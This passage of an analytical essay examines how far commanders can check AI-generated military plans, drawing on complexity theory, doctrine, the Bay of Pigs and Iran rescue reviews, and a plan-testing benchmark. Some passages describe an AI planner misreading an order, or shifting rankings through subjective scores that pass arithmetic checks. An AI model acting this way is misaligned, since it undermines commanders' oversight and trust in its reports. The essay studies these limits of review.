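Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk observe in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that knowing a plan exists is of little use if nobody can write it down, so they study plans whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Under that limit, classical planning is in NP, because the written plan is a short certificate. A headquarters sets a much stricter limit, since people have to read the plan and carry it out.

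This is the best case for relying on checks of AI-written plans. A weak checker can confirm the work of a much stronger planner, even if the plan was extremely hard to find. But the result holds only for the formal description, which in the example has infantry who cross by boat always holding the far bank and engineers who start a bridge always finishing it. If actions have uncertain effects, even evaluating a fixed sequence of them can become hard.

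### The five tests in American doctrine

American military staffs screen courses of action with five standard tests. The joint and Army planning manuals list the same five as the Marine Corps, although joint doctrine uses "adequate" where the other two use "suitable". The short definitions in the table come from the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*. The table separates what a computation can settle in each test from what needs judgement.

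| Test | Definition | A computation can settle | People must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable (adequate) | Accomplishes the task and purpose | Whether the listed tasks include the assigned one | Whether completing them would serve the purpose |
| Feasible | Accomplishes the mission with the time, space and resources available | Whether the plan's demands exceed those limits | Whether the force is strong enough to succeed |
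| Acceptable | Worth the cost | The sum of the estimated costs | Whether the gain justifies them |
| Distinguishable | Differs from the other courses of action | Differences in routes, units and timings | Whether those differences matter |
| Complete | Addresses all the tasks | Whether each listed task has a unit, a place and a time | Whether the list omits a necessary task |

Under the Marine Corps definition, a plan is "feasible" only if it would accomplish the mission with the resources available. Arithmetic can show that the brigade has enough fuel and shells for everything in the plan, but not that the plan would succeed. An officer who reads "feasible" on a computer's report could easily assume that the computer has established both.

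Suitability is harder still to compute. Justin Lynch, a former Army officer who led defence studies at the Special Competitive Studies Project, warned Breaking Defense about what he called the Thomas Becket problem. In 1170 knights loyal to Henry II took the king's angry words literally and murdered Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. An AI system trying to follow an order could misread it in the same way. If told to keep the enemy from using a river crossing, it might propose blowing up the bridge. The explosives, timings and transport could all be correct, but the plan would be useless to a commander who needs the bridge for a later advance.

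Completeness is easy to check against a written list of tasks, but orders leave some tasks unstated. The order to take the crossing might not mention clearing mines from the approach road. Checking whether courses of action are distinct has a similar difficulty. An AI system could produce ten plans with different units and start times that all depend on surprising the enemy at the same bridge. A program would find many differences between them, but an experienced officer might consider them variations on the same idea.

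Passing the five tests isn't enough for a plan to be adopted. Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* describes further criteria that the commander chooses, such as speed, risk, political considerations, protection of the force and limits on casualties. Staffs can turn these into scores and weights, and anyone can check the addition. But a score of eight out of ten for surprise is someone's opinion, and an AI system that assigns the scores can change the ranking without making an arithmetic error. Whatever the scores, doctrine leaves the final decision to a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount.

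### Correct arithmetic on wrong data

Even where a computer can settle part of a plan, wrong input figures can lead it to approve the wrong choice with correct arithmetic. In the weapon-target example, the best assignment assumes that weapon A has a 0.8 chance of destroying the radar. If the true chance is 0.4, that assignment leaves 6.3 instead of 3.1, and the shortcut's assignment becomes the best of the eight, at 6.2.

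The formula also assumes that weapons succeed or fail independently, which *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) includes in its problem definition. Suppose B and C use the same guidance signal and tend to miss together. In the worst case, C never hits the battery when B misses, so the battery's chance of survival is 0.3 instead of 0.15. The expected surviving value then rises from 3.1 to 4.6, even though every individual probability in the table is right.

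Information about the enemy is usually the least certain input to a military plan. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe how staffs study the terrain, assess the enemy's capabilities and then predict the enemy's likely courses of action. They warn that imprecise work at this stage makes the predictions less accurate, and that manoeuvre plans based on them may fail. The paper proposes a design and doesn't measure how often this happens. They also note that there are few public evaluations of systems that automate the whole process.

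If the AI system supplies both the plan and the road times, the check shows only that its figures are consistent with each other. A staff can guard against some bad data by collecting the figures independently. Engineers can measure a bridge, and drivers can time a road. Other inputs are forecasts, even when they look like ordinary logistics data. The figure of 300 shells a day, for example, depends on how hard the enemy fights. If the guns need 450 a day, the same 4,200 shells last just over nine days, but the brigade has orders to hold the crossing for fourteen.

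## Why can a plan carry no proof that it will succeed?

Even if the staff measured every road, counted every shell and forecast the guns' consumption correctly, the planner couldn't attach a certificate proving that the brigade would still hold the crossing on day fourteen. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the definition of NP requires something that a military plan lacks.

### What the checker never receives

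In that definition, the checking procedure V receives only the problem x and the proposed proof w, so whether w solves x depends only on those two pieces of text. V can confirm that a 47-hour route meets the convoy's deadline because x includes the driving times. If a truck breaks down on the way, the route is still a correct answer to the problem as written.

For the river crossing, x would be the order and everything the staff know, and w would be the plan. But success also depends on s, the actual state of the world over the two weeks, including the enemy's real strength, the weather and what both sides do. The relation is therefore Success(x, w, s), and the commander has only x and w when the plan needs approval. Even if someone proved that P equals NP by finding a fast algorithm, the algorithm couldn't supply s.

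The planner can include a guess about s in the problem, and a computer can then check the plan against that guess. The fuel and target calculations worked this way. To extend them to the whole operation, the staff would also need a rule for determining who wins when the forces meet. How far combat models can provide such a rule is a separate question. The staff can learn s only by carrying out the operation, so they must judge the plan before they know s, just as someone must review the code in Leike's example before running it.

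The problem x can change too. The order specifies fourteen days of control, but a government wants the crossing for some purpose, perhaps to force a ceasefire. If the brigade holds the bank and the enemy refuses to negotiate, the general may report a success that the prime minister considers a failure. Governments also revise their aims during a war. In Korea in 1950, the aim of the United Nations forces grew from repelling an invasion to unifying the country, then shrank again after China intervened.

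Planners also can't know some of the facts that the plan assumes. Scouts may be able to count the enemy's tanks, but they can't tell how many soldiers will run when the shelling starts. A neighbouring state that allows overflights can later withdraw its permission.

### Three judgements behind one approval

When a reviewer calls a plan "sound", the word can mean three things: that its parts fit together, that it is a good plan if its assumptions hold, and that those assumptions are true. A computer can do much of the checking that the parts fit together. Deciding whether the plan is good, given its assumptions, takes military judgement, and checking the assumptions themselves requires evidence from outside the document.

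A plan's chance of success if its assumptions hold can be much higher than its overall chance. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of success if five assumptions all hold, and fails if any of them is false. If each assumption is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, all five hold 59% of the time, and the plan's overall chance of success is 47%. A reviewer could honestly report either 80% or 47%, and a commander told only that the plan is "sound" won't know which figure the reviewer meant.

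A more capable AI planner could improve the 80% and might estimate the five assumptions better than the staff can, but it can't attach evidence that nobody has collected.

### The Joint Chiefs review a landing in Cuba

In January 1961 the new American president, John F. Kennedy, asked the Defense Department to review a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan to overthrow Fidel Castro. About 1,000 people, most of them Cuban exiles, would take part in a landing near the town of Trinidad, on Cuba's south coast. They would hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings. If Castro's forces drove them out, they would join guerrillas in the mountains. Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000.

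The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent their evaluation to the secretary of defense on 3 February. They had examined the depth of water at the beaches, the size of the parachute drop zone and the number of transport aircraft. They had also estimated that Castro's army would need until the second day after the landing to gather enough troops for a strong attack, and about two more days to coordinate it.

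The Chiefs also found faults in the plan. Only 18 of the 826 soldiers in the ground force had logistics duties. The companies due to land from the sea had never practised it. Under the plan, the guerrillas were to join the exiles inside the beachhead, but the Chiefs thought they should hold their own ground outside it so that the landing force could retreat to them.

| Judgement | What the Chiefs concluded about Trinidad |
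|---|---|
| The parts fit together | There were enough aircraft and supplies, but too few people to handle the supplies |
| The plan is good if its assumptions hold | The landing should succeed even against light opposition, but supply would fail against determined resistance |
| The assumptions are true | Popular support and the Cuban Army's ability to counterattack were both "unknown factors" |

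The two unknowns mattered most because the Chiefs expected the Cuban Army to destroy the beachhead eventually unless Cubans rose up or the exiles received substantial reinforcements. Even the Chiefs' view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on "second and third hand reports". They warned that the air strikes could fail if the CIA was wrong about Cuba's air defences and Castro had jets and pilots to fly them.

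The Chiefs concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". They didn't attach a number to the phrase, so one reader could take it to mean 30% and another 60%. At the end of their study, they wrote that they expected the force to be able to land, and to join the guerrillas if necessary. They used "fair chance" for the remaining objective, holding out long enough to set off uprisings, which they said depended on popular support and politics rather than on purely military factors. A military staff was therefore estimating the chance of a political event whose main cause it had just listed as unknown.

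Kennedy later appointed the Cuba Study Group (1961) to investigate the operation. The group's narrative quotes the Chiefs' conclusion at length, including that ultimate success would depend on political factors. Two paragraphs later, it shortens the conclusion to "a fair chance of success", without the word "ultimate".

The Chiefs had also asked for an independent inspection of the exiles, and three officers visited their base in Guatemala in late February. According to the Cuba Study Group, the officers put the odds against achieving surprise at about 85 to 15, because so much activity at the bases was visible. Their air evaluation added that the attack would fail without surprise, since a single armed aircraft could sink most of the invasion force. Together, these statements limit the chance of success to about 15%. But when the Chiefs approved the officers' report on 10 March, they told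 the secretary of defense to expect initial success because Castro wouldn't know where the force would land. His uncertainty was a reason to hope for some surprise, but in the passage the Study Group quotes, the Chiefs don't reconcile that hope with the officers' odds.

### The site changes and the approval remains

On 11 March Kennedy asked for a less conspicuous operation. He wanted to remove Castro, but he also wanted the United States to be able to deny responsibility, and the two aims conflicted. The CIA needed a quieter place with an airstrip long enough for bombers, so that the bombing raids would seem to come from inside Cuba. Within days it proposed the Bay of Pigs, in the Zapata area, about 100 miles west of Trinidad.

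The Study Group later asked how long the Chiefs had spent on the alternative sites and was told "About one hour," according to the *Memorandum for the Record* in Foreign Relations of the United States. The same record includes the remark that at this stage there was "no plan—only concepts". The Chiefs' written evaluation of Zapata didn't mention air strikes. The general who had briefed them recalled that they understood there would be strikes on the day of the landing but none before it.

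The Chiefs judged the Bay of Pigs "feasible" and the best of the alternatives to Trinidad, which they still preferred. According to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Summary of Print Volume X*, they also warned that the site was hard to reach, which might limit popular support. In February they had said that ultimate success would depend on such support. Kennedy approved a revised plan on 16 March, and a witness told the Study Group that he didn't think anyone had presented the Chiefs' preference for Trinidad at that meeting.

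Moving the landing away from Trinidad also removed the fallback of guerrilla fighting. Planners had liked Trinidad partly because it was near the Escambray Mountains. According to a planning record in the National Archives, Castro couldn't use tanks or artillery against the exiles there, and 600 to 1,000 guerrillas were already fighting in the mountains. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether a defeated force could still become guerrillas. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, replied that it would have to withdraw from Cuba.

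But the Foreign Relations of the United States summary of the Study Group's findings states that the president and his senior officials approved the operation largely because they believed the force could turn to guerrilla warfare. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported in May 1961 that the force had received no guerrilla training after the agency organised it as a brigade, although its original members had trained as guerrillas before that. The CIA also reported that three of the exiles' leaders had refused even to discuss evacuation.

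The Chiefs had accepted the fallback for one stretch of coast, but officials still believed in it for another. Reviewers of AI-written plans could easily make the same mistake, because an AI system can move a landing site and rewrite every annex in minutes. The new version may be as consistent as the old one, even though people's earlier judgements no longer apply.

Kennedy still had doubts in April. A telegram from the CIA's chief military planner, a Marine colonel who had just visited the exiles, largely settled them. The colonel reported that the exiles' leaders were very confident and that he was too.

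### A failed landing is a poor grade for the plan

The exiles landed on 17 April and surrendered on the afternoon of 19 April. Their defeat does not settle whether the Chiefs' evaluation was right, because the force landed at a different site from the one the Chiefs had studied closely. On the eve of the landing, Kennedy also put off the air strikes planned for the next morning, and Castro's remaining aircraft sank two of the supply ships. The Cuba Study Group named a shortage of ammunition as the immediate cause of defeat, although the logistics plan had provided plenty. It also blamed inexperienced soldiers for wasting what they had.

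The battle didn't test the assumption about popular support either. Witnesses told the Study Group that the exiles needed to hold their ground for about a week to provoke enough uprisings, but they held it for less than three days.

The defeat did provide evidence about some of the separate assumptions. Bissell admitted afterwards that the CIA had underestimated Castro's organisation, his speed and his will to fight. The CIA had also believed that Castro's T-33 jet trainers were unarmed, but they were armed and their pilots flew them well. The Chiefs had warned of this danger in February without knowing whether it was real.

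Even with the whole battle to study, the investigators disagreed about what air superiority would have changed. Admiral Arleigh Burke's record of a meeting in June places General Maxwell Taylor and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, on one side, and Burke and Allen Dulles on the other. (Dulles ran the CIA and Burke was one of the Joint Chiefs, so two of the four investigators were partly reviewing their own work.)

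Luck makes it even harder to judge a plan by its outcome. Suppose half of all plans are good and succeed 70% of the time, and half are poor and succeed 40% of the time. A third of the failures would then come from good plans, and 36% of the successes from poor ones. Running each plan many times would separate the two groups, but a commander runs one plan once. Rejected plans are never carried out, so nobody knows what would have happened at Trinidad.

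### Who reviewed the Iran rescue plan?

Nineteen years later the Chiefs approved a plan to rescue the hostages held at the American embassy in Tehran. The plan had received less outside review than the one for the landing at Trinidad. In April 1980 eight American helicopters set off for a desert landing site. The next stage required six. Only six arrived, and not all of them were fit to continue, so the force gave up the mission.

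The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), known as the Holloway report after the retired admiral who led the inquiry, describes how the plan was checked. The planners considered having a small group with special operations experience examine the plan as it developed, but decided against it to protect secrecy, so in effect they reviewed their own work. The Chiefs received three briefings without their usual staff support. As far as Holloway's group could discover, nobody issued a final written plan before the mission. The Chiefs might have asked sharper questions if they had been able to read one in their own offices.

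William Odom, a military officer on the National Security Council staff, had attended one of these briefings. In *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, he recalled wondering "how they could know what they pretended to know about feasibilities".

An independent reviewer might well have questioned the number of helicopters. The planners had 18 months of reliability data, which seemed to support eight. Holloway's group thought that planners less constrained by secrecy would have wanted at least ten, and more probably eleven. If each helicopter independently had an 80% chance of being usable (an invented figure), the chance of having at least six usable would be 80% with eight helicopters and 99% with eleven.

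But the helicopters weren't independent, because they all flew into the same clouds of suspended dust. The plan's weather annex had a table of how often such dust occurred, by place and month, but the pilots said nobody had told them about it. The planners had kept the forecasters away from the crews for secrecy. Checking an assumption can also put a plan at risk, and the planners had rejected a weather reconnaissance flight because another aircraft on the route might attract attention.

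Holloway's group thought that continuous independent review could have made a critical contribution, but didn't claim that it would have saved the mission. The group also concluded that the operation had been feasible, that it was probably the best plan available and that the decision to launch it was justified. The group was right to judge the decision separately from the outcome, because a justified mission can still fail. But its conclusion that the operation was feasible remains a judgement, because the assault on the embassy never took place and the failure in the desert provides no evidence about whether it would have worked.

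### Doctors and engineers don't have proofs either

A doctor can't prove that a drug will cure the next patient, an engineer can't prove that a bridge will stand for a century, and investors know even less about next year's prices. They all act anyway, often sensibly. A commander who rejected every plan that lacked a proof would be holding plans to a standard that none of these professions meets. Refusing to act also has risks, and nobody can prove that it will turn out well.

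This reply is correct, but these professions have other supports in place of proof, and war plans have only some of them.

Doctors judge treatments by comparing them. If two treatments have success rates of 70% and 40%, and 200 patients receive each, about 140 recover in one group and 80 in the other, a difference too large to put down to luck. Commanders can't compare war plans this way, because no second brigade faces an identical river with a different plan, and past crossings were made against other enemies with other weapons.

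Engineering relies partly on testing components and adding a margin for error. An army can do both, for example by timing its engineers as they build a bridge and by planning for spare boats. The planners of the Iran mission tested its parts carefully in exercises but never rehearsed the whole mission. They also included few spare helicopters, partly because a larger force would have been harder to hide.

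Investors spread their money over many bets and judge advisers on long records. A commander can't split a brigade among fifty river crossings, but a staff can build up a record by breaking plans into smaller forecasts. An AI planner might predict how long a bridge will take to build, when the enemy's reserves will arrive and how many trucks will break down. If it gives each of a hundred such forecasts an 80% chance, about eighty should come true. A commander could use this record to judge how far to trust the planner's numbers for bridges and trucks. The record would be little help in judging a forecast of whether a population will revolt, because revolts are rare and differ from one another.

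People in all three professions can also commit in stages and stop if new evidence suggests they will fail. Similarly, the Joint Chiefs recommended in February 1961 that popular support in Cuba be evaluated continuously until the decision to go ahead. Kennedy kept the right to cancel the landing until 24 hours before it began. The requirement for six helicopters gave the force in Iran a clear reason to stop before it reached Tehran.

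Stopping points are probably the most useful support a commander can demand from an AI planner, if each one names an assumption, the evidence that would disprove it and the last moment at which the force can turn back. They work best for assumptions that someone can check in time, such as the number of working helicopters. They are much less useful for assumptions about the enemy's intentions, because an enemy who sees boats gathering on the river bank can decide to fight somewhere else.

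## What does an enemy's response do to the cost of checking?

The table of driving times stays the same whichever route the convoy takes, but an enemy that learns or guesses the route can blow up a bridge on it.

Suppose the roads between the 20 depots cross 40 bridges, and the enemy can destroy any five of them before the convoy leaves. There are 658,008 ways to choose five bridges from 40, and 847,660,528 ways to choose ten if the enemy can destroy that many. A convoy that can cope with losing any five bridges can also cope with losing fewer, so smaller sets need no separate check.

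A single route is no longer enough, so the planner lists fallback routes, and the convoy takes the first one whose bridges are all standing. The commander can still check each route's time with 21 additions, but must now also check that, for every set of bridges the enemy could cut, at least one route on the list works.

A computer that tests a million sets of cuts per second would check the five-bridge cases in under a second and the ten-bridge cases in about 14 minutes. Checking becomes difficult when the number of cuts grows with the number of bridges.

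| Bridges | Ways to cut 5 | Ways to cut a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15,504 | 15,504 |
| 40 | 658,008 | 847,660,528 |
| 80 | 24,040,016 | 3.5 × 10^18 |

At the same speed, the last case would take more than 100,000 years. If the number of cuts is fixed at five, the count grows polynomially, no faster than the fifth power of the number of bridges.

A check can be easy even when there are many cases. Suppose the enemy can't cut bridges but can delay the convoy on any five of the 21 legs of one fixed route. There are 20,349 sets of five legs, but the worst one consists of the five legs with the longest possible delays. If the route normally takes 41 hours and those delays are 2, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1 hours, the commander can add these numbers to find that the convoy gets back in 47.5 hours at worst, without checking each set.

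Some lists of fallback routes also have short proofs. If six routes share no bridges, at least one will survive any five cuts, because each cut can stop only one route. Five routes are never enough if each crosses a bridge, because the enemy can cut one bridge on each. The hard lists have many routes that share bridges in complicated ways. Goerigk, Kurtz and Poss (2019), in *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty*, proved that finding the worst case for a given list of prepared solutions is NP-hard. Their proof uses the set cover problem. In the convoy example, each bridge "covers" the routes that cross it, and the enemy looks for five bridges that together cover every route on the list.

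### "There is" and "for every"

Complexity theorists write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", and they classify problems by how the two alternate. Without an enemy, the planner asked whether there is a route that meets the deadline. That question has one ∃ and is in NP, because such a route proves the answer is yes.

Checking a written list of fallback routes has one ∀:

∀ cuts: some route on the list works.

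This is a coNP question, because five bridges that stop every route prove that the answer is "no". Asking whether any good list exists puts an ∃ in front:

∃ list ∀ cuts: some route on the list works.

Problems of this form make up the class Σ2p (pronounced "sigma two p") if the list and the cuts are short and a computer can quickly check whether a given list survives given cuts. The list alone no longer proves that the answer is "yes", because the checker must still confirm that it survives every set of cuts. Producing the plan is still at least as hard as checking it, but checking may now be hard too.

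Now suppose the commander trusts the convoy to work out a new route after seeing which bridges are down. The claim becomes:

∀ cuts ∃ route: the route avoids the cuts and meets the deadline.

This is the form of Π2p, which reverses the quantifiers of Σ2p. The checker faces an alternation even without a written list, because it has to solve a new routing problem for each set of cuts.

| The commander's question | Form | Class |
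|---|---|---|
| Does this route meet the deadline? | none | P |
| Does any route meet it? | ∃ | NP |
| Does this list of fallback routes survive every set of cuts? | ∀ | coNP |
| Does any such list exist? | ∃∀ | Σ2p |
| Can the convoy always find a new route after the cuts? | ∀∃ | Π2p |
| Can preparations made now ensure that it always will? | ∃∀∃ | Σ3p |

These classes are levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which Larry Stockmeyer introduced in 1976. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses into P, so all these questions have polynomial-time algorithms. Most researchers expect each level to be harder than the one below.

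### What researchers have proved about interdiction

A question written with two quantifiers can still be easy. To show that it is hard, researchers prove that it is complete for its class, as the convoy's original question is complete for NP.

In an interdiction problem, an attacker chooses which parts of a network to disable. Grüne and Wulf (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions* that many of these problems are Σ2p-complete, including the travelling salesman version. In that version, the question is whether the attacker can choose at most k roads so that every tour within the limit uses at least one of them. The convoy has the opposite question, whether a tour within the limit remains whichever k roads the enemy cuts, so its problem is Π2p-complete. The result holds even if every road takes the same effort to cut.

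An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (Grüne and Wulf, 2023), contains more than 70 completeness results. Some are for two-stage problems, in which a planner makes some decisions in advance, learns which costs have gone up, and then makes the rest. The two-stage travelling salesman problem, for example, is Σ3p-complete.

The difficulty of checking a plan depends largely on how hard the last move is. If the convoy only has to reach one depot, a computer can quickly find the fastest remaining route, so this move adds little difficulty. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues note in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) that interdiction problems of this kind stay in NP. But if the defender can first protect some roads against attack, choosing which ones to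 protect becomes Σ2p-complete. They proved the same for a problem of defending an electric power grid.

Researchers call these three-step problems defender-attacker-defender models. *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (2020) traces the framework to work on protecting critical infrastructure. It studies a problem in which a defender vaccinates some points of a network, an attacker infects others, and the defender then tries to contain the spread. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues later showed that this problem is Σ3p-complete even when every point has the same value and costs the same to protect or attack.

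The same jump happens in classical planning, where a program such as VAL can check a plan by stepping through it. Behnke and Steinmetz (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, studied a version in which an opponent acts first and tries to make the planner's goal unreachable or expensive. When both sides' plans must be short, deciding whether the opponent can do enough damage is Σ2p-complete, one level above ordinary planning. Without the length limit, both problems are PSPACE-complete, because allowing very long plans already makes ordinary planning that hard.

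Behnke and Steinmetz's second result concerns meta-operators, which are closer to how officers write orders. A meta-operator is a summary action that stands for any sequence of detailed actions with the same effect. "Put a bridge across by hour 11" is similar because it leaves the method to the engineers. To verify a meta-operator, a checker has to confirm that in every situation where its conditions hold, some sequence of actions produces the stated effect. Behnke and Steinmetz proved that this is Π2p-complete when the sequences must be short. An order made of such tasks is easier to read than a detailed schedule, but it may be much harder to check, because the checker has to confirm that each task can be done.

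### Are real enemies this dangerous?

All these results concern worst cases and problems that grow in size, while a commander has one road network and an enemy with limited means. If the enemy's aircraft can reach only 15 of the 40 bridges, there are 3,003 ways to cut five, compared with 658,008 if they can reach all 40. A staff officer might reasonably say that checking a real plan is easier than the theory suggests.

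A plan can often be checked without trying every possible enemy response. Suppose the commander wants to know whether the convoy can always find a new route after the enemy cuts five bridges, and a laptop needs five seconds to find a route for each set of cuts. Going through all 658,008 sets would take 38 days. A faster method starts by finding one usable route. The enemy has to cut at least one bridge on that route to block it, so the program tries cutting each of those bridges in turn. It finds a new route after each cut and repeats the process until five bridges are cut. If no route crosses more than eight bridges, this takes at most 37,449 searches, or about two days. With ten cuts, the same method could need more than a billion searches.

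Standard software does well on some of these problems too. Goerigk and colleagues tested their methods on knapsack problems, which involve choosing items under a weight limit, and on shortest-path problems. They used a commercial solver to calculate the worst case for each set of prepared solutions, even though they had proved that this calculation is hard in general. Their exact method for finding the best set could handle only small problems, but approximate methods found good sets quickly. In a related model, checking is easier than producing even with an attacker. Goerigk and Khosravi (2023), in *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty*, found that the worst attack on a given solution takes only linear time to compute, while finding the best solution is NP-hard.

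Other second-level problems have gone unsolved despite much more effort. Grüne and Wulf mention one from voting theory that two researchers set as a challenge in 2016. Its input is very small, but it was still unsolved when Grüne and Wulf wrote. They argue that the solvers that made many NP-complete problems manageable are much less successful on second-level problems.

Relying on the enemy's limits also adds an assumption to the plan. The figure of 3,003 is correct only if the enemy can't reach the other 25 bridges with missiles, saboteurs or a bribed guard. The calculation is smaller, but the checker now needs intelligence about the enemy to know whether that assumption holds.

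### Bridges that turn out to be missing

So far the convoy has known which bridges were down before it left. In a real operation, the drivers might not find out until they reach the river. Computer scientists study this as the Canadian traveller problem, named after a driver who discovers snow has blocked the road ahead.

Suppose six equally long roads lead to a depot, and the enemy has blocked five of them just before the end. In the worst case, a convoy tries all five blocked roads, turning back each time, before it takes the open one. It travels eleven times as far as if it had known which road was open. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (Bellitto, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) recounts Stephan Westphal's proof that no fixed rule for choosing roads can guarantee a ratio lower than 2k + 1 on every network, where k is the number of blocked roads. The extra distance comes from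 missing information, so a faster computer wouldn't reduce it.

Hidden cuts also make planning harder. Without a fixed limit on the number of blocked roads, deciding whether the traveller can be sure of arriving on time is PSPACE-complete. The traveller and the blocker take turns, so the question is whether there is a first move such that for every response there is a second move, and so on, with the number of alternations growing with the network.

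Fixing the number of cuts limited the cases when the cuts were known in advance, but it helps less here. Bellitto and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with four blocked roads. The traveller has to remember which roads were open as well as which were blocked, and there can be exponentially many combinations. In one of their examples, the traveller passes an open road without taking it and then finds another road blocked. If the first road had been blocked too, the enemy would have no cuts left, and the traveller could safely drive on. Because the first road was open, the traveller should go back and take it.

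The problem is much easier on a network of one-way roads where the convoy can never return to a place it has left. Bellitto and colleagues solve it quickly on large networks by working backwards from the destination and recording, for each junction, the longest time the enemy can force the convoy to take with each number of cuts remaining. Suppose three roads leave a junction and the enemy has one cut left. If the enemy saves the cut for later, the trips by these roads take at most 7, 10 and 12 hours, so the convoy chooses the 7-hour road. If the enemy uses the cut here, the trips take 5, 8 and 9 hours, but the enemy blocks the 5-hour road and the convoy needs 8 hours. The enemy therefore uses the cut here, and the method records 8 hours for that junction with one cut remaining.

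Simple two-way networks can be manageable too. *The Canadian Traveller Problem on outerplanar graphs* (2024) gives a strategy that can be computed quickly for networks where all roads are equally long and the map can be drawn with no roads crossing and every junction on the outside edge. The traveller never goes more than nine times as far as someone who knew the blockages in advance.

The general problem is hard even when the enemy is too disorganised to choose its targets well. *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012) shows that minimising the expected cost of the journey is still PSPACE-complete when each uncertain road is blocked at random with probability 1/2.

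### Why a plan is not a strategy

A plan is usually a sequence of actions, whereas a strategy in game theory gives an action for every situation the player might face. The convoy's commander could ask for a strategy as a table listing the best route for each set of five cuts. At 50 lines a page, the table would fill more than 13,000 pages.

The river crossing is harder to check. If the enemy chooses one of three actions on each of the fourteen days, there are 4,782,969 possible sequences. Reading them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about nine years.

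The branches in an operational plan cover only a few of these sequences. Staffs write them for the most likely or most dangerous enemy actions and expect the commander to improvise the rest. This is sensible, but it means the commander approves only a small part of a strategy.

An alternative is to ask for a conformant plan, which *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) defines as a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting situation and with every possible effect of the actions. The plan can be short, but finding one of limited length is Σ2p-complete. According to *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026), uncertainty about the starting situation or the effects moves the problem to the second level. A conformant plan may also not exist. For example, if every route crosses a bridge, no single route can avoid every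 set of five bridges.

A strategy can also be a short rule, such as "take the fastest road that is still open". A commander could check such a rule much like the list of fallback routes. One sequence of enemy moves that defeats the rule is enough to refute it, but a single failed attempt doesn't prove that the rule always works. However, some games in PSPACE that a player can win probably have no winning rule that is both short and quick to apply. If they all had one, PSPACE would be no larger than Σ2p, which most complexity theorists doubt.

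An AI system could serve as the rule by re-planning every day of the operation. The commander would then be approving decisions that the system hasn't made yet, in situations that nobody has described.

### An enemy who deceives or learns the plan

A strategy can depend only on what the commander sees. Suppose the enemy will attack the crossing from either the north or the south, and the brigade has one reserve battalion, which can defeat the attack if it is sent to the correct side. If the enemy puts dummy tanks on both sides, the commander has a good plan for each attack but can't tell which one to use. *Constructing Conditional Plans by a Theorem-Prover* (2011) makes the formal point that having a plan for every starting situation doesn't guarantee a conditional plan that covers them all. A checker who tests each plan only against the attack it is meant for could approve both without noticing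 that the commander won't know which to choose.

Checking a plan "for every response" also treats the enemy as if it knew the plan. Suppose a convoy can take one of two roads, and the enemy can ambush only one. A worst-case check rejects both roads, because an enemy who knows which one the convoy will take can ambush it there. But if the convoy's commander tosses a coin just before leaving and tells nobody the result, the convoy has an even chance of avoiding the ambush, whichever road the enemy picks. Those odds hold only if the enemy doesn't learn the result, so the checker has to judge how well the headquarters keeps secrets.

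An AI planner could make plans harder to keep secret, because an enemy with the same system and similar information might generate much the same plan without having to steal it. An enemy with a copy of the planner could also practise against it to find the responses it handles badly. Leike's example of Go programs that lose to simple tricks suggests that a planner could have such weaknesses.

### One fatal response

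A fatal response, like other flaws, can be quick to confirm once someone has found it. If an analyst names five bridges that stop every route on a fixed list, the commander can cross off the routes in minutes. (Critics and debate, discussed later, try to make use of this.)

If the convoy may re-plan, naming five bridges isn't enough, because the analyst also has to show that no other route meets the deadline. That claim may have no short proof. The planner can rebut it by producing a route that does, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

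If the analyst finds no fatal response, the strength of that evidence depends on the search. If 1% of the possible sets of cuts are fatal, testing 300 random sets gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one set in 658,008 is fatal, the chance is about one in 2,200. Random testing usually finds common weaknesses but will probably miss a rare one, and an enemy needs only one and can search for it deliberately.

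### A test of plans against simulated responses

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, September 2026) reports a small experiment on testing courses of action in this way. It introduces COA-Bench, a benchmark with 50 invented scenarios based on five templates, such as intercepting ships at sea or evacuating civilians. In each scenario, a program generates courses of action for two sides, BLUE and RED. Each course of action is a structured list of actions, sometimes with a conditional branch, and the program gives it a quality score that rewards effectiveness and subtracts cost and risk.

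The researchers kept BLUE's course of action fixed in each scenario and varied how RED chose its response. RED either took a single random response or drew several and kept the one with the highest quality score. A simple combat model then determined which side won.

| RED's method | BLUE's average advantage | BLUE's wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One random response | 0.516 | 46 |
| Best of eight by quality | 0.485 | 41 |
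| Best of eight by quality and fit with doctrine | 0.488 | 40 |

BLUE's advantage kept falling as RED drew more responses, reaching 0.479 with sixteen. Vidra and colleagues conclude that a course of action may look strong against one response but weaker against several. A commander who sees a plan tested against a handful of responses should expect a determined enemy to find a better one.

But the experiment doesn't show whether RED found weaknesses in BLUE's plans. The advantage score is

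(BLUE's quality − RED's quality + 2) / 4

so RED lowers BLUE's advantage by raising its own quality, whatever BLUE has planned. The best of eight random draws will usually score higher than a single draw. In the convoy example, by contrast, the enemy's best cuts depend on which bridges the routes cross.

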